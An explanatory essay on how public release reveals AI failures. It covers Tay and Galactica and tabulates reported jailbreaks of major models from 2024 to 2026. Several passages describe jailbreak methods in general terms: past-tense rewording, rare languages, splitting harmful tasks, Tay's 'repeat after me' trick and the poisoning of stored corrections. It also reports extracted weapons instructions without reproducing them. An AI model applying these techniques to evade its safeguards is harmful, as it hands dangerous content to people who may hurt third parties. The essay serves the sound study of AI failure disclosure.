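# How public release exposes AI failures within days, and what that costs

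## What does it mean for the public to find an AI system's failures?

Companies test AI systems before release, but users then find faults that the tests missed, sometimes within hours. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within days of opening it to the public in 2016, and Meta did the same with its science-writing model Galactica in 2022. Cases like these have led many people to claim that releasing a system to the whole public reveals its faults faster than a limited release would, but also exposes everyone to them before they are fixed.

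The claim is that public release exposes failures quickly and that those failures do harm before they are fixed. Either part could be true without the other. If a trial with a few thousand people would have found the same fault just as soon, releasing the system to millions did not help find it sooner. The harm also depends on how long the repair takes. A fault found within an hour may hurt very few people if it is fixed an hour later, but a great many if the fix takes three weeks.

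OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has argued for learning from real use. In *Our approach to AI safety*, it writes that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it cannot predict every way people will abuse its technology. *How we think about safety and alignment* goes further, presenting release as an aid to safety because developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, objected in Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025) that harmful behaviour may reach the real world before the developer has fully dealt with it. He was talking about gradual rollouts, so his concern applies even when a company releases systems to a steadily broadening group, as OpenAI says it does. Both sides seem to accept that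 real use reveals faults, but they disagree about whether users should be the ones to encounter them.

In an invented example, a chain of garden centres launches Marrow, a chatbot that answers questions about plants, at nine on Monday morning. At nine on Wednesday, a customer posts a screenshot online. She had asked in Welsh whether the pods of laburnum, a poisonous tree, are edible, and Marrow told her to cook them like peas. The company fixes the fault at nine on Friday.

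A *failure* is behaviour of a released AI system that its developer did not intend or had promised to prevent, such as the laburnum answer. *Time to discovery* is the time from release to the first public report of the failure, here 48 hours. *Time to repair* is the time from that report until the developer fixes the failure or withdraws the system, here another 48 hours. *Exposure* is the number of uses, or of people affected, across both periods.

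Some arithmetic shows why the search and the repair need separate treatment. Suppose Marrow handles 10,000 conversations a day and one in a thousand sets off the fault. That produces ten bad answers a day, or forty over the two days of searching and two days of repair. If Marrow had ten times the customers and they found the fault ten times sooner, in about five hours, roughly twenty people would still get a bad answer before the discovery. But the repair would still take two days, and at a hundred bad answers a day it would add two hundred more, for a total of 220 instead of 40. More users may well shorten the search, but they don't shorten the repair unless their complaints make the engineers work faster.

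Time to discovery is also a crude measure. It runs until the first public report, which can come long after the first bad answer, because a customer who believes the answer has no reason to report it. A private email to the company does not count as a public report.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared fault-reporting system, draws different distinctions. It defines a "flaw" as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A "hazard", which security professionals call a "vulnerability", is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. An "incident" is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. In those terms, Marrow had a flaw before anyone asked it about laburnum, and the incident occurred when somebody did.

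### Language models, safeguards and jailbreaks

Marrow, like ChatGPT, would run on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to answer or continue the text it receives. The text a user types in is called the prompt. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, to bring its outputs closer to what the developer is training for. Engineers don't write the answers or the rules for producing them.

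In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that the mathematical target in training only partly matches the developer's aim. Predicting the next word is not the same as being accurate and helpful. Researchers also often cannot trace how a particular prompt led to a particular answer. So somebody has to ask the question to find the laburnum mistake, because nobody can read through a language model as a programmer might read through ordinary code.

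Safeguards are measures that protect against harmful behaviour. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others work outside the model, such as a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks harmful requests to the larger one or harmful answers from it. Developers also monitor how people use their accounts and can cut off those who misuse the system. Tighter safeguards also produce more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. For example, a classifier that blocked every mention of poison would also block a parent asking which garden plants to keep away from a toddler.

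A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. It can be simple. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rewording a harmful request, for example into the past tense, got round a model's safety training. Safeguards can also fail when the prompt is in a language uncommon in the training data, or when the user breaks a harmful task into smaller steps.

A universal jailbreak is a single method that unblocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, which makes it far more serious than one stray answer. In the tests for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every jailbreak the testers tried, while numerous universal jailbreaks worked on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

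Jailbreaks differ from the laburnum mistake in who gets hurt. The laburnum mistake gave the customer a false answer. A jailbreaker gets the forbidden answer they wanted, and any victim may well be someone who has never used the system. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to how many people a jailbreak affects.

### Routes to the public

A system can reach the public by several routes, and many systems take more than one of them in turn.

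| Route | Who can use the system | Who hears of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The developer's own staff | The staff, and outsiders only if the developer publishes its results |
| Red-teaming: appointed testers deliberately try to make the system fail | The testers, who may be employees or outsiders | The testers and the developer |
| Bug bounty: a programme pays outsiders for the faults they report | Invited researchers, or anyone if the system is already public | The finder and the developer, then others if the terms allow disclosure |
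| Limited preview | Customers or partners whom the developer has picked | The developer, and anyone the guests are free to tell |
| Canary release: the first small stage of a rollout, which the developer watches for faults | A small share of ordinary users, who may not know they have the new version | Usually the developer's monitoring team first |
| Staged rollout: successively larger groups, with a decision to go on or stop at each step | Each group in its turn | Mostly the developer at first, and more outsiders as the groups grow |
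| Open demo: a public trial version | Anyone who visits while it is up | Anyone, as soon as a visitor posts about it |
| General release | Anyone, including businesses that build it into their own products | Anyone, often at the same moment as the developer |

Testing inside the company can find faults before they harm customers, but performance in these tests does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. In one study they cite, models that researchers tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models.

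Red-teamers can do better than a fixed test because they adapt their attacks to the system. But their results depend on who is on the team and what instructions they have, and a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

A bug bounty invites outsiders to look for failures and keeps their findings private, at least at first. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 channels for reporting AI faults, including bounties, and found that nine allow public disclosure and only three let the reporter stay anonymous. A bounty's scope can also be narrow. Google's vulnerability programme, for example, accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack. Organisations that receive reports do not share them with other groups by default, even though the same flaw can affect many developers' systems.

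Longpre and colleagues partly blame this confusion for the many jailbreaks that people post on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. Posting a working jailbreak both reports a fault and shows others how to exploit it, so exposure may rise just as the fault is discovered. The *AI Security Leaderboard* team instead sent the full findings to the companies first and left operational details out of the public version.

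Developers have long given language models a limited preview before a wider release. OpenAI says in *Language model safety and misuse* that it first released GPT-3 and InstructGPT as private betas. Previews can also include people who aren't customers. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes staged releases in which outside auditors and expert red-teamers get access before the general public.

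The canary release comes from ordinary software engineering. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, and an evaluation that helps decide whether to proceed. In its example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. The example assumes that spotting the fault and rolling back take about as long with the canary as without it. That seems reasonable for a web service that returns an error code whenever a request fails. It is much less obvious for a chatbot, because Marrow's laburnum answer would have looked like any other successful reply.

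Google's engineers regard canarying as effectively a form of A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the others keep the old one. The software-engineering article *Canary Release* distinguishes the two because an A/B test can need days to gather enough data, whereas a canary rollout should finish in minutes or hours.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) argues for widening access to AI systems step by step, because this gives the developer more time to notice problems and may limit the damage they do before they are noticed. This kind of staged rollout takes one system to larger and larger groups, whereas OpenAI's "iterative deployment" releases a series of systems to the public and uses each to learn about the next. Fortune remarked that OpenAI's account of its approach did not mention staged deployment. The governance researcher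 Robert Trager told the magazine that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's releases would be like that. The faults people find in one model are a weaker guide to the next if the two models are very different.

The same people can complain about an open demo or a general release, but people depend more on a system after general release. Visitors to a demo are mostly curious. After a general release, other businesses may have built Marrow into their own websites, and withdrawing it would break those too.

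Whether a developer can withdraw a system depends on how it gives people access. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model), downloadable, and fully open. A developer that gives access through its own interface can monitor use and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces this arrangement, called "structured access", to the researcher Shevlane. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The developer can publish a better version, but the old copies keep the fault, so time to repair has no clear end.

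### Discovering, demonstrating and causing a failure

People say that the public "found" a failure when they mean quite different things, and only some of them support the claim about speed.

The laburnum answer was a discovery. Nobody at the garden centres had tried that question in Welsh, and the company first learned of the failure on Wednesday. People who argue that wide release makes systems safer have this kind of case in mind.

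Suppose instead that the company's testers had noticed before launch that Marrow sometimes makes up Latin names for plants, but judged the fault minor and went ahead. On Thursday a comedian asks Marrow about a weed in his garden, gets a ridiculous name, and shows it to two million followers. He has demonstrated a known fault, so the engineers learn nothing new about the model, though they may learn that people mind the fault more than expected. The public embarrassment may also prompt the company to fix it sooner. But if the testers kept their notes private, the comedian's post is the first public report, and anyone measuring time to discovery will credit the public with finding a fault that the company found weeks earlier.

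Now suppose that Marrow stores customers' corrections and uses them in later answers. Pranksters spend an evening "correcting" it with abuse, and the next morning Marrow repeats the abuse to people asking about tomatoes. The pranksters exposed a real weakness, since the company should have checked strangers' corrections before using them. But they also caused the failure, because no customer would have seen the abuse without their attack. A jailbreak is a milder case. The gap in the safeguards was already there, but the forbidden answer appears only because somebody worked to get it. A larger public contains more people willing to try, so a quick failure after a big launch may partly reflect the number of attackers.

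A jailbreak may be a discovery if the developer did not know the trick would work, or a demonstration if its red team had already reported it. Outsiders often cannot tell which. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal evaluations, but do not disclose much of that information. A screenshot can establish that a system failed in public, but showing that the public found the fault first would also require the developer's test records from before the launch.

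## What did the public find in Tay and Galactica?

Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica are the usual examples of the public exposing an AI system's faults within days. Tay's users attacked the bot and exposed a weakness that Microsoft says it had overlooked, but Galactica's users mostly publicized a fault that Meta already knew about.

### Tay, March 2016

Tay was a chatbot that answered people on Twitter (now X). Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search team unveiled it on Wednesday, 23 March. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* described its persona as a good-natured young American woman whose replies were meant to amuse people. Microsoft also meant the bot to learn from its conversations, and promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she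 gets" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, 2016). This invited ordinary users to talk to Tay, but it also suggested to people with worse intentions how they might influence the bot.

Microsoft had some reason to expect a friendly reception for Tay. Since 2014 it had run a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which had about 40 million users by the company's count. Some press coverage gave 40 million as the number of conversations, which would make XiaoIce a much smaller trial. Santa Clara University published a comparison of the two bots that cites a New York Times account of young Chinese people messaging XiaoIce every day, often when they were heartbroken or had lost a job. Many told it they loved it. Nobody seems to have reported a major incident.

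Microsoft had tested Tay too. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, wrote afterwards that his colleagues had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies and stress-tested the bot before inviting a wider group to talk to it. Outsiders could see some of the filtering. When someone brought up Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014, Tay gave a safe, canned reply. So Microsoft had clearly thought about people steering the conversation towards ugly subjects.

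Users began abusing Tay within hours. The easiest method took no technical skill. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported that anyone could tweet "repeat after me" at the bot and it would post whatever came next. Outsiders still don't know whether the engineers built this in or the bot picked it up from users. Tay also posted offensive replies that nobody had dictated. When one user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered, "It was made up".

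Microsoft started deleting the worst tweets while Tay was still running. Some of the remaining replies were nearly identical statements that all genders are equal, which led a few journalists to suspect that staff were now editing them. Microsoft suspended the account about 16 hours after the launch. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, or about 100 times a minute. A person checking the tweets by hand would have had roughly half a second for each, so the automatic filters were the only real protection. It is unclear how many of the tweets were offensive. It is also unclear how many people saw the offensive ones, since anyone on Twitter could read a reply without having spoken to the bot or agreed to test it.

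On Friday 25 March, Lee apologised on Microsoft's blog. He blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users who had exploited a vulnerability. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", for which it took full responsibility. He also defended testing such systems with many people, often in public, though with great caution, because he thought developers could not predict every kind of misuse without learning from mistakes.

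Microsoft inadvertently put Tay back online on 30 March during testing, the company said. According to the News-Letter, engineers had by then stopped the racist and sexist remarks. Tay instead posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Because each of these tweets mentioned Tay's own username, they appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took Tay offline again and never publicly relaunched it. Tay's successor, Zo, appeared that December.

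The second failure suggests that attackers don't deserve all the blame. Trolls may have set off the first, but the repeating loop was just a bug, as far as anyone has reported. Accidentally releasing the system to a large audience was a poor way to find it.

### Could Microsoft have seen it coming?

Many people at the time thought Tay's failure could have been foreseen. The technology blog The Loop, in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), called both the outcome and Twitter's behaviour entirely predictable. Motherboard wrote that Microsoft seemed to have missed that Twitter is often a hub for abuse, and noted that Lee had cited XiaoIce's very different experience to explain the oversight. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared Tay to IBM's question-answering system Watson, which had begun to swear after its makers fed it Urban Dictionary, a website of slang. The press had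 reported the Watson incident in 2013, before Tay's release.

The critics are surely right that somebody was going to try to abuse Tay. Lee hardly denied it, since he said that the company had prepared for abuse and missed one form of it. It is harder to say whether Microsoft should have foreseen the particular trick, but "repeat after me" is a children's game, and half a dozen testers told to make Tay say something horrible might well have thought of it in an afternoon. If so, Tay is weaker support for developing in public than Lee thought, because although Microsoft's testers missed the weakness, a smaller group of more hostile testers might have found it.

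Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce had a huge number of users for more than a year before Tay's release, but their conversations gave the company no warning of what would happen to Tay. Perhaps XiaoIce didn't have the same weakness, since the two bots were similar but not identical. Or perhaps hardly anyone had a reason to look for it. Someone who tricks a chatbot in a private phone conversation has no audience, whereas on Twitter the result appears in public under the name of a Microsoft product. Either way, Microsoft had learned a good deal from XiaoIce about people who enjoyed chatting with a bot, but very little about people who would try to make one misbehave.

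### Galactica, November 2022

Meta released Galactica, a family of language models for scientific work, on 15 November 2022 and put a demo online for anyone to try.

*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes language models of five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. Most language models learn from text scraped from the web, much of it of poor quality. The Galactica team trained theirs on a smaller, cleaner collection of 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 83% of which came from 48 million scientific papers. The rest included computer code, encyclopedias, and databases of chemicals and proteins.

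Training on clean data worked well in several tests. For example, the team gave models the names of 434 well-known equations and asked for the formulas. The largest Galactica model got 68.2% right, against 49.0% for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

Taylor and colleagues wanted models that could produce literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes. Their ultimate aim was "a single neural network for powering scientific tasks". In publicity that VentureBeat (2023) quoted a year later, Meta said its model could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems, write wiki articles and scientific code, and annotate molecules.

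Scientists tried Galactica on subjects they knew. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, found that it cited papers that did not exist. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) also reported a test by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who said that 85% of the information in a Wikipedia-style article it wrote about him was false. According to CCStartup (2022), another user got a wiki entry about a fictional research paper called "The benefits of eating crushed glass".

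Black wrote that Galactica's answers worried him because they were wrong or biased in every case but "sounded right and authoritative". He expected such text to slip into real submissions. Researchers would then be cited for papers they had never written, and later papers would copy the false citations.

In a 2022 letter to his readers, *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributed Galactica's made-up content to the gap between predicting text and getting facts right. He wrote that nobody yet had a clear technical way to close that gap.

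Other complaints concerned the demo's content filter. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reported that the filter blocked requests about "racism" and "AIDS" with a reminder that this was a scientific language model. These were fairly bad false positives, since many scientists study AIDS. Meanwhile, other users easily got authoritative-sounding articles from racist prompts.

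Meta switched off the Galactica demo on Thursday 17 November, about two days after its release on Tuesday. It is usually said to have lasted three days, which counts both the Tuesday and the Thursday. In its statement, Meta thanked people for their feedback, described the demo as paused, and said the models were still available to researchers.

### LeCun's defence

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was unhappy that the Galactica demo went offline. "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" he tweeted. He said Galactica was a demo rather than a finished product, and that it was a convenience for authors, much as a driving assistant is for drivers, and no substitute for thinking. According to Ng, he also pointed out that people had worried for some time about the misuse of language models and that it largely hadn't happened. The Decoder also saw no sign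 at that point of the flood of AI-written fake news that many had predicted, although capable models were already freely available.

The complaint about casual misuse has some merit. If somebody asks for an article about eating crushed glass and gets one, that isn't obviously a failure. The best answer came from the writer of the blog AI Weirdness, who had asked the model plenty of silly questions herself (it told her that the largest nuclear reactor made of cheese was a 160-megawatt unit in France). But people have to tell the model what they are looking for, and a model that will find it whether or not it exists is no use for research. She then tried questions that a researcher might ask. Galactica gave the maximum output of a room-temperature microwave laser as about 11 watts, which she said was roughly a billion times too high. Meta had already closed the demo, so she ran these tests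 on a smaller published version of the model, which may have been worse than the one in the demo.

The driving comparison doesn't help LeCun much either, because a driver can see when the assistant drifts out of the lane, but a reader who needs Galactica's explanation can't check it. Two researchers writing in The Conversation asked Galactica to explain ideas from their own fields and found that it used the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms. They could tell because they were experts, and they concluded that a summary only an expert can verify has no use as an explanation.

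### What had Meta already reported?

The limitations section of Taylor and colleagues' paper on Galactica does not mention the model's tendency to make things up, the fault that brought the demo down two days later. It does say that the team used only open-access papers and did not separate the effect of their special training prompts from the effect of the scientific text. It also warns that the model tends to cite popular papers and should not be relied on for general knowledge. It advises caution with chemistry because the model does not represent the three-dimensional shape of molecules.

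The Galactica paper does acknowledge the problem. Its review of earlier work warns that a model which stores facts in its weights may blend them together, which it calls "hallucination". It raises hallucination again in explaining how the model writes citations, because smaller versions were more prone to inventing titles. Under future work, it says that language models need a way to ensure their output is correct and factual, and that this is critical before anyone builds products on them.

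Galactica's researchers also published its results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models give true answers. The largest Galactica model scored 26% on the multiple-choice version. They noted that this beat the other models they compared but was still low.

The citation tests are even closer to what users complained about. In the hardest one, the team took 1,869 passages from scientific papers, cut each off just before a citation, and asked the model to name the cited paper. The largest model was right 36.6% of the time. It scored 51.9% and 69.1% on two easier sets. The accuracy score doesn't show how many of the wrong answers were invented papers, which were Black's particular worry, and how many were real ones. Taylor and colleagues presented all this as good news, and in one sense it was, because the best search-based method managed only 8.2% on the hardest test,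 but the model still named the wrong paper there almost two times out of three.

Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, later wrote that the team "were aware of what potential criticisms would be" but lost sight of the obvious under their workload. The programmer and blogger Willison (2023) reposted his statement a year after the launch. The team, which had only eight people, put four disclaimers about hallucination on the demo and released a base model "without checks". A base model has learned to continue text but has had little training in how to respond to people. Taylor's memory of events may well have become more favourable over the year, but the passages in the paper date from the time of the launch and fit his account.

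Time to discovery is therefore an odd measure for Galactica. Meta itself was the first to report publicly that the model got facts and citations wrong, so the time was about zero. The two days before the withdrawal measured how long it took many annoyed scientists to persuade Meta to withdraw the model.

The racist articles are less clear-cut, because Galactica had scored much lower for toxicity than other models in Meta's tests. The team gave the model 5,000 opening phrases, had it continue each one 25 times for 20 tokens, and scored the results with an automatic system. But 20 tokens is about a sentence, so the test didn't cover what would happen when a user asked for a whole article defending a racist claim. The content filter suggests that Meta expected some requests like this, but it isn't public whether anyone there knew how easily users would get past it.

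### Discovery, demonstration or cause?

Tay's users seem to have exploited an overlooked weakness, while Galactica's users seem to have demonstrated a known one, though both descriptions are somewhat simplified.

Users plainly caused much of Tay's failure. Most people would never have seen those tweets if nobody had set out to produce them. The attackers also discovered something, if Lee is right that Microsoft had not known this particular trick would work. The only evidence for that is Microsoft's word, but the admission is probably honest, because a company in trouble has less motive to admit a critical oversight than to blame a "coordinated attack". Microsoft knew about the more general danger, that people would try to make the bot say vile things, well enough to have written canned replies.

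Tay's answer about the Holocaust is harder to blame on users, because it came in reply to a direct question that any tester could have asked. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether Tay would have given that answer from the start, in which case users discovered an existing flaw, or picked it up from abuse earlier in the day, in which case they caused this failure too.

Galactica's users taught Meta a few things. The filter's refusal to discuss AIDS was probably news to anyone who hadn't tried the topic. The team had also hoped to learn what scientific questions people would ask, for use in later training, but by Taylor's account this went badly because journalists asked about everything except science. However, Meta had already published figures on the model's main fault, its unreliability. The model was as unreliable on Thursday as it had been on Tuesday, and only the company's idea of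 how people would react had changed.

Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, more or less confirmed this to VentureBeat. She said that the gap between what people expected and what the research could do had been too big, and that Meta withdrew the demo to avoid misleading people into using it. She described the launch as low-key and Galactica as purely a research project. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's publicity, which suggested that Galactica would help people write papers, or with the report in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* that Meta had encouraged everyone to try the demo. *Galactica’s dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) likewise found a wide gap between the promotion and the model's "abysmal outputs".

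The withdrawals also differed. Nobody could use Tay after Microsoft suspended it, but people could still download Galactica's models after Meta closed the website, as the AI Weirdness tests show. Closing the site addressed Pineau's worry that casual visitors might believe what they read. It did much less to address Black's worry about mass-produced fake papers, since anyone who wanted to produce them could still get a copy of the models.

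When Meta released its Llama model in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get access. LeCun said this was because of the vitriol Meta had received when it made Galactica available to everyone. Within about a week, somebody had posted a download link to Llama's weights on the message board 4chan.

### Why did ChatGPT stay up?

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks after Meta closed the Galactica demo. ChatGPT also made things up, and people noticed straight away, but OpenAI kept it online. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, from DeepLearning.AI, described a huge number of tweets from people testing ChatGPT's limits, and found that it had the same weaknesses as earlier models but wrote more skilfully.

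One possible reason is that OpenAI had been frank. It wrote in its launch post that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and that this was hard to fix, partly because the training process had no source of truth to check answers against. A report that The Hustle linked to noted similar warnings in the chat window, where the company also said it wanted outside feedback to make its systems safer. But four disclaimers didn't save Galactica's demo. Perhaps people accept a warning more readily when the product doesn't claim to organise the whole of science, because a false date matters less to someone who wants a limerick than to someone who wants a literature review.

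ChatGPT was also probably nicer to use. OpenAI had people rank alternative answers and trained the model towards the ones they preferred. Galactica's demo ran on a base model, and Taylor and colleagues had suggested that further training to follow instructions would be useful. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’*, thought that ChatGPT had reached "a certain threshold of reliability" despite its troubling shortcomings. Pineau claimed that Galactica invented less than other models because of its scientific training. The TruthfulQA results support her claim a little, since Galactica scored 26% and the two open models compared with it scored 21% and 19%. Neither was ChatGPT, though, so these scores don't show whether ChatGPT or Galactica made more up.

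LeCun's explanation was about money and reputation. Futurism reported him as saying that Google and Meta "have a lot to lose by putting out systems that make stuff up". According to Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative*, he also tweeted that established companies have less to gain from flawed public demos than "cash-hungry startups". Popular Science agreed that OpenAI, which wasn't yet making a profit, could take risks that the bigger firms couldn't.

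He had an obvious interest in this account, which makes Meta's retreat look prudent, but others outside the company said something similar. Ng thought that some of the hostility to Galactica came from widespread distrust of Meta, and that a smaller or more trusted firm would have had more leeway. He gave the example of Stability AI, which had released its image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and faced little criticism. Galactica was also Meta's second embarrassment in a few months. Carpenter recalls the heavy criticism that summer of its chatbot BlenderBot 3, which gave incoherent and offensive answers and repeated conspiracy theories.

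Microsoft launched Bing Chat within three months of ChatGPT, even though Tay had already failed publicly, so size alone can't be the reason. But by then ChatGPT had shown how much there was to gain.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected ChatGPT to become so popular so quickly. According to an account that Willison quoted, staff ran a betting pool on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president tweeted that it had reached a million users within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, hadn't realised ChatGPT had launched.

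It is hard to say how much each of these reasons mattered, because there are only two launches to compare and they differ in so many ways. Popularity probably counted for a lot. Meta withdrew a demo that scientists were ridiculing, whereas OpenAI would have had to withdraw something that a million people had just started using. In both cases the public spotted the fabrications at once, and the company had already admitted to them. ChatGPT's fabrications reached far more people than Galactica's, partly because most people who encountered them wanted to keep using ChatGPT.

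## How soon after launch are jailbreaks found?

Since 2024, people have claimed jailbreaks within hours or days of several major launches, though most of these claims concern easier targets than the most dangerous requests. Over roughly the same period, government testers who time their own attacks have found that it has become much harder to get some models to answer those most dangerous requests.

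### GPT-5's first day

Within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, at least three security companies, NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX, claimed to have bypassed its safeguards, according to *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* in the trade publication SC Media. OpenAI had trained the model with a new method called safe-completion, which it said gave safer and more helpful answers than training a model simply to refuse. A spokesperson told SC Media that red-teamers inside and outside the company had spent about 5,000 hours testing the model.

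The companies said they had got instructions for making explosive devices. NeuralTrust and Tenable both chose the Molotov cocktail, which SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* describes as a common test to prove a jailbreak. The answer shows that the safeguard failed, but it probably gives an arsonist little that he couldn't have found elsewhere, since petrol bombs long predate chatbots.

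SPLX also ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and scored GPT-5 at 13.6% for safety when it had no safety-related system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts ahead of the user's messages). With a basic one, the score rose to 57.1%. The lower score therefore applies to the bare model, which a business might build on, and is a poor guide to what an ordinary ChatGPT user would encounter. SPLX judged the older GPT-4o more robust, whereas the two models had scored about the same in OpenAI's own results on an academic jailbreak test.

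Five thousand hours is roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person, or an hour each for 5,000 curious people on launch day. The jailbreaks don't prove that the testers missed these gaps. The testers may have spent most of their time on worse dangers than petrol bombs, or they may have found the same gaps and thought them minor, in which case the three companies demonstrated a known fault, much as Galactica's users did. OpenAI's spokesperson didn't clarify this, telling SC Media only that the company keeps making its models more robust against jailbreaks.

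### Launches from 2024 to 2026

There is less evidence for many other launches, and several claims come from one person, who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. The technology site Dataconomy reported that over about a year and a half he had jailbroken nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (Gülen, 2025) credited him with doing the same to gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download.

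*Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026), a press release from the Seoul company AIM Intelligence, says that the company's team got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to give detailed instructions for making sarin gas and the smallpox virus. The press release came out on 11 February, five or six days after the model's launch (AIM Intelligence dates the launch to 6 February and other accounts to the 5th). Unless someone else reported a jailbreak earlier, that is how long it took for one to become public, rather than the half hour that the headline suggests.

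The claims about Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from the AI Security Leaderboard tests, which the nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models, some of which had been out for months, so the announcement's date is weak evidence of how soon after launch anyone could have broken them.

The table gives the earliest public claim found for each launch. Earlier ones may well exist.

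| Model | Launch | First public claim found | Who made it | Independent confirmation | How serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Within hours or days | Pliny the Liberator | None found | Unclear |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Two days after launch | NeuralTrust | None found | Unclear |
| gpt-oss | Early August 2025 | Within hours | Pliny the Liberator | None found | Unclear |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Within a day | NeuralTrust, Tenable, SPLX | Three companies made similar claims separately | Instructions for simple explosive devices |
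| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | By 11 February 2026 | AIM Intelligence | None found | Filters bypassed; the published example was a joke presentation |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 or 6 February 2026 | 11 February 2026 | AIM Intelligence | None found | Instructions for chemical and biological weapons, as claimed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | 29 July 2026 | FAR.AI | No second test found | 249 universal jailbreaks |
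| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Spring 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | A government body made the claim itself | Universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, at second hand | FAR.AI's simpler attacks all failed | Universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests |
| Grok 4.5 | By July 2026 | 29 July 2026 | FAR.AI | No second test found | 448 universal jailbreaks |
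| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | None found | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | None found | – | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, with restricted access | None found | – | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | None found from outsiders | – | – | OpenAI itself reported weaker resistance in early tests |

The row for Claude Fable 5 is bare because its jailbreak and withdrawal that June need a full account of their own.

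Only Grok 4, gpt-oss and GPT-5 have a jailbreak claim clearly dated within two days of launch, and all three came out in the summer of 2025. The belief that every new model is jailbroken on its first day therefore rests on few dated cases, plus the general report about Pliny.

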